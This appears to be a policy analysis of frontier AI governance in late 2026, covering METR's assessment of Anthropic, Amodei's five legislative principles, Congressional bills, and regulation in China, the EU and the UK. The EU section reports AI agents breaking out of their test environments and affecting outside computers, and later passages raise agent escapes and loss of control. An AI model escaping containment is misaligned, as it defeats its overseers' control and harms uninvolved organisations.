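In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers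 go faster.

The reason is plausible, because a description of what speeds up AI research also shows others how to do it. But outsiders cannot check it, and the redactions covered the subject on which METR had corrected the company, so readers have to trust METR's judgment without seeing the basis for it. They are still much better off than under the accord, which would have allowed Anthropic to confine the whole assessment to a board paper.

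Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners whom American bank regulators station inside large banks. But a bank does not choose its examiners, and they report to an agency that can restrict its business. METR has no such agency to report to. It can, however, tell the public that Anthropic got something wrong, while bank examiners' findings are normally confidential.

### Amodei's five principles

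On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked Congress to supply that missing power. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company that broke ranks could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. He proposed five elements for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe them in detail:

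1. A company would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever it began to train the model or use it internally, and not only at release. It would have to report serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or private testers that they license, would test every frontier model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
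3. Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with roughly an employee's access.
4. A company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later frontier models until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. Safety work would be exempt.
5. An agency would set thresholds of ability, and a company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety measures had kept up. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power but proposed no figures.

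The waiting period addresses the loop that worried the employees in July, in which each model speeds up work on the next. If a company finished a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep its newest model out of research for about half of the time before the next one arrived. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would take up less than a tenth of that time. Amodei was asking for a law that would impose on everyone a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic had accepted alone, which is consistent with his argument about competition.

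Testing and thresholds would change who decides more than the other items, because they would give officials the final say over whether to delay or stop, and some say over what to build. Amodei attached the condition that decisions to block should follow a defined administrative process, so that officials could not make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The June episode may well have prompted this condition, as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had followed no such process.

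The weak point is the agency that would make the decisions. Amodei gave CAISI as an example of a qualified body, but that tiny office would have to judge whether safety had kept pace with ability, a question on which the companies' own scientists disagree, and then defend a refusal against firms with billions of dollars at stake. Congress would have to build the regulator while writing the law.

Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips and data centres while American companies slowed down. He said Anthropic was already taking steps such as moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, but presented these as experiments, not permanent commitments.

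OpenAI took a related position on the same day. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen also relay an Axios report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their strongest internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

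### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the same rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were starting to use.

The arithmetic behind the charge is sound. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would earn that in under seven hours at its third-quarter rate of revenue, while a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue would spend half its revenue on compliance. But Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so neither the start-up nor a business adapting a small model would have to pay. That answers most of what Sacks said about small custom models. He still has a case that the costs could protect the leading companies, because a start-up would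 have to start paying them when it reached the frontier and began to threaten those companies.

Two other features of the plan are hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. A waiting period most restricts the company with the strongest model, which in late 2026 was Anthropic or OpenAI. Amodei also opposed two things that large companies usually want from federal legislation. He wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from negligence suits. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and may have gained from looking responsible, but a company that wanted the law to protect it would have asked for those protections.

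VandeHei and Allen mention the counterargument that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting small developers therefore weakens the charge of regulatory capture but leaves those models outside the rules. Congress could address both concerns by basing the rules on what a model can do, whoever made it, but some small developers would then have to pay for tests.

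Others found the plan too weak. Mowshowitz supports all five principles but doubts that risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's safety law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

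### Bills in Congress

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban would take the decision whether to build it away from both companies and officials. Superintelligence would be hard to define, because nobody can be sure in advance which model people will be unable to control. Trump's renaming order had also made the term harder to use by calling on Congress to write "super intelligence" into law as the term for all AI. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% "super intelligence".

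The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan wanted to use to put a civilian agency in charge of reviews, is closer to what the companies had already promised. It covers internal risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation, so it would turn much of the accord into law. Of these measures, only Sanders's proposed tax, payable in half of the leading companies' shares, would transfer ownership. None of these measures had become law by early December.

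| Proposal | Who would decide whether a dangerous model goes ahead | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company, after hearing from its auditor and board committee | In force as a promise |
| FRONTIER Act | The company, under oversight by a civilian agency | Before Congress |
| Amodei's five principles | The government, after testing | An outline, not a bill |
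| Sanders and Casar's ban | Congress, in advance | Before Congress |

The Congress elected in 2024 ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the administration would veto whatever Democrats passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, which Democrats cannot reach without many Republicans. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful, because she thought voters had shown in the midterm elections that they were unhappy about AI and some Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

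Public opinion gives her some support, because most people in the Verasight survey wanted the government to be able to block risky releases, a power the accord leaves out.

Meanwhile, states had passed most of the binding American rules. Crowell & Moring lists state duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, compulsory safety audits in Illinois, and new California laws, signed in October, that set up a process for validating AI auditors. The California process could matter for the accord, because a company that hires an auditor by 31 December will have to explain why others should trust the auditor's competence. The accord cannot displace these state laws because it has no legal force, but a federal statute could. The dispute over whether federal law should set a minimum standard or prevent states from going further may therefore affect the companies more than any promise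 they signed in September.

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that Congress should go further and create an expert agency with power over safety testing, competition and data. They object to the government using export law to suspend Anthropic's models in June and then settling the matter in private talks. They warn that laws written for other purposes pile up like hasty patches in old software and make each new rule harder to write.

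## How China, the European Union and the United Kingdom deal with AI companies

By December 2026 Congress had passed none of the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for, and the US government still influenced the companies mainly through contracts, requests and a disputed use of export law. China requires chatbots to be approved before the public can use them, the European Union has a law backed by fines, and the United Kingdom relies on voluntary agreements.

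### China

Most of China's leading AI developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are private companies. Officials have little need to take over these companies because they can influence them in many other ways, which is why The Cairo Review calls the system "state steering".

China's most formal method is registration. Since August 2023 a company has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, before offering the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. Developers can prepare for this test more easily than for the classified American one. It mainly covers the content of a model's answers, not its skill at hacking.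 The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally, so a developer can use a powerful model in its own research without registering it.

The Communist Party also works inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three members work, which gives officials a regular channel to a company's staff. The state sometimes buys a very small stake too. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. By comparison, the US government's 9.9% stake in Intel came without a board seat.

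Access to state customers and computing power gives Chinese AI companies reasons to cooperate with the government. The government body that supervises China's centrally owned companies has pushed them to invest in computing power and support industrial uses of AI. The five-year plan that began in 2026 provides for model evaluation, national coordination of computing capacity and government purchases of computing services. The US government also offers contracts and infrastructure, but the Chinese government controls many more potential customers because it owns the biggest banks, telephone networks and power companies.

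Beijing also seems to influence which chips companies buy. President Trump said it had largely refused to let them buy Nvidia's H200 because it wanted China to develop its own chips, according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* cites an estimate that Chinese chipmakers held 41% of the home market for AI chips. American export controls would also have helped them, so the figure does not show how much Beijing's pressure mattered. If the policy forces a developer to use weaker chips, its training slows.

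By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms in China also needed official approval to travel abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Officials chose them for the importance of their work as well as their rank. In September the authorities told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed permission too, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). China introduced these restrictions before 2027, the year in which Cheng and Katzke set a scenario where Washington restricts researchers' travel.

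Beijing also treats the sale of an AI company to a foreign buyer as a leak of technology. After Meta paid $2 billion for Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore, Beijing demanded that Meta undo the deal and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China.

### Why Beijing has reason not to seize the companies

A state takeover of Chinese AI companies could damage the abilities that make them useful. The Cairo Review argues that Chinese developers need elite engineers, contact with open research, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. A nationalized laboratory that lost its best people and spent its time reporting to officials could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Chinese policy gives this argument some support, since a 2025 law reaffirms the place of private firms in the economy and official plans stress better pay and easier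 movement between companies and research institutes.

The travel limits already create a smaller version of the same risk, because engineers with global ambitions may leave China early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. The Chinese government evidently accepts losing some recruits to keep the experts it has.

According to the Cairo Review, Beijing could tighten its control over AI companies further if, for example, a vital company resisted guidance, a serious safety or political incident occurred, or a crisis broke out over Taiwan. It says the most important trigger would perhaps be a dangerous American breakthrough while China still depended on private firms whose interests differed from the state's. Even then, it expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any formal takeover. Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's treatment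 of Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override its security claims. American pressure on American companies may therefore strengthen the case for more state control in China.

A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon is also harder to imagine in China. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI companies were deeply involved in military work, though a secretive state might not leave much evidence. More importantly, several leading Chinese developers publish their model weights. An army can download and use these models without a contract, so the developer has no chance to refuse.

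### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

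These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them in four ways:

1. It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92).
3. It can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU (Article 93).
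4. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The largest possible fine, three per cent of a year's sales, equals about 11 days of sales. If Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for four quarters in a row, that fine would be about $2 billion. Exclusion from the European market could cost the company far more, but European customers would also lose the model, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate.

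The first test of these powers concerns the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in summer 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, convened the Act's panel of scientific experts on 9 October, and on the panel's advice the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission received the companies' replies to two rounds of questions on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

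According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter said in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

The companies have a serious defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and these agents were in tests. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which slightly strengthens the Commission's case, but neither company meant to test its agents on other people's computers.

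The Commission's better argument may be that the duty to assess systemic risks expressly covers risks from a model's development. The companies could reply that the duty applies only to models already on the market. No court had settled the point.

### A published law and a classified threshold

A company subject to the AI Act can read the threshold, its duties and the maximum fine before it starts training, and it can challenge a penalty in the EU's courts. Anthropic had no such warning before Lutnick's letter in June. RUSI considers this contrast the central issue, since governments may have good reasons to inspect a model but outsiders cannot see the American criteria.

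Publication has drawbacks, however, because developers can prepare for a test they have read, and a fixed computing threshold goes out of date. The Commission can partly make up for an outdated threshold by classifying a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk because of its abilities. The White House could publish its procedure, the companies' rights and the limits on officials while keeping the test questions secret.

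The European law also leaves important terms vague. Its code of practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the phrase. RUSI adds that companies are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. By early December the Commission had only asked questions despite its legal powers, whereas American officials had delayed models without a licensing law.

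### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is far better funded than CAISI but has no legal right to examine a model. Companies give it access before release under voluntary agreements. The British government's 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which cover cooperation on public services, investment and security, are also non-binding. This voluntary approach helps companies trust AISI, since they can show it a flaw without handing evidence to a regulator.

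In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's national cyber director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK's AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an American official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

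AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes this as a resumption of testing. But Google was not one of the companies in the reported request, and Narayan did not list all the models, so his announcement does not show that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports his warning that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

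Narayan also promised to amend a cybersecurity bill so that organisations would identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. That could give Britain a legal right to this information, depending on which companies the bill covers, since most of the important developers are American.

### Britain's sovereign model

Britain is also paying for AI that it can control. In January 2025 the government said it wanted a home-grown challenger to OpenAI. By April 2026 it had a £500 million Sovereign AI programme that invests in start-ups, speeds up visas and offers each company up to 1 million GPU hours on public supercomputers (a GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip), according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*.

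Cosine, one of the chosen companies, is building a model called Lumen Sovereign on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. BT, BAE Systems, Lloyds and other large firms have signed memoranda to help design it. Customers will run the model on their own machines, so no foreign government could switch it off. Cosine aimed to have it ready by the end of 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026), and was still developing it in late October.

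The available computing power makes it unlikely that this will be a frontier model, as Cosine calls it. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, 1 million GPU hours provide about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. This is roughly a fourteenth of the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and a seventieth of 10^26. Cosine may get more than the standard allowance, and better methods reduce the computing needed. Still, the model's planned uses, such as checking suspicious bank transactions and reviewing legal documents, suggest a dependable specialist model. It could keep a bank's work going if the US government cut off access to American models, but it is unlikely to replace Mythos for finding software flaws.

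### What governments can do when Washington cuts off access

| Decision | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | Companies | Companies, with state plans and customers steering them | Companies | Companies, with the state funding some British ones |
| How securely to keep it | Companies | Companies, with state limits on staff and foreign sales | Companies, to a legal standard | Companies |
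| Who may have it | Companies, unless Washington intervenes | State approves public services | Companies, unless the Commission restricts sales | Companies and Washington |
| What it may be used for | Contracts and existing law | State | Law bans some civilian uses | Contracts and existing law |
| Whether to delay or stop | Companies, under informal pressure | State, before public release | Commission, within the EU market | Companies |

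The EU can keep an American model out of Europe but cannot make a company supply one. After the June cut-off of foreign users, getting access was the more pressing problem for America's allies. The EU could threaten to restrict other American products in return, but a trade fight would hurt both sides, and most countries are too small to make such a threat.

Companies can promise to resist government orders, as Microsoft did when it pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud services. But a lawsuit takes time, while an export order takes effect immediately, and Anthropic complied with such an order within hours.

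A government can also use models whose weights anyone can download. The American or Chinese government can stop future versions, but neither can recall a copy already running in another country. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times. Governments that adopt these models still have to check them for hidden flaws and political bias. Many countries rent computing power from American cloud companies, so a downloaded model makes them fully independent only if they also have their own data centres.

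In the longer term, Britain aims to make itself hard to exclude. Technology secretary Liz Kendall argued in April that the country should excel at a few parts of the AI supply chain that others cannot do without, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, shows that this can work for a small country, though it took decades to reach that position. Expertise in testing models is quicker to build but gives less leverage, because AISI can use it only on models that companies agree to share.

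### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China could both affect everyone else's access to AI, and in 2026 they began to discuss its dangers. The trade board that resulted from the May summit in Beijing appeared not to cover AI or advanced chips, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Officials from the two countries held a separate exchange on AI in September, the first under Trump.

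During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to continue this dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's official list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers the subject in three sentences. The same week, Trump ruled out a joint slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

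The incident channel between the United States and China depends on arrangements that neither government had described. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to warn each other. The United States had no federal reporting law for frontier AI in December 2026, so Washington might learn of an escaped agent only if the company chose to report it. In mid-November neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

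Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Sharing them would be useful even between rivals, because a Chinese agent that escapes a badly designed test could attack American computers. But it would not commit either government to delaying a model that failed the tests.

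Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Chinese account in which Xi speaks more generally of keeping AI under human control. Even Bessent's version might allow one officer to approve a long list of targets that an AI had chosen.

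The rivalry over computing power continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers could rent in overseas data centres. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent presented the human-control agreement as separate from that rivalry and said that American companies needed to keep their lead.
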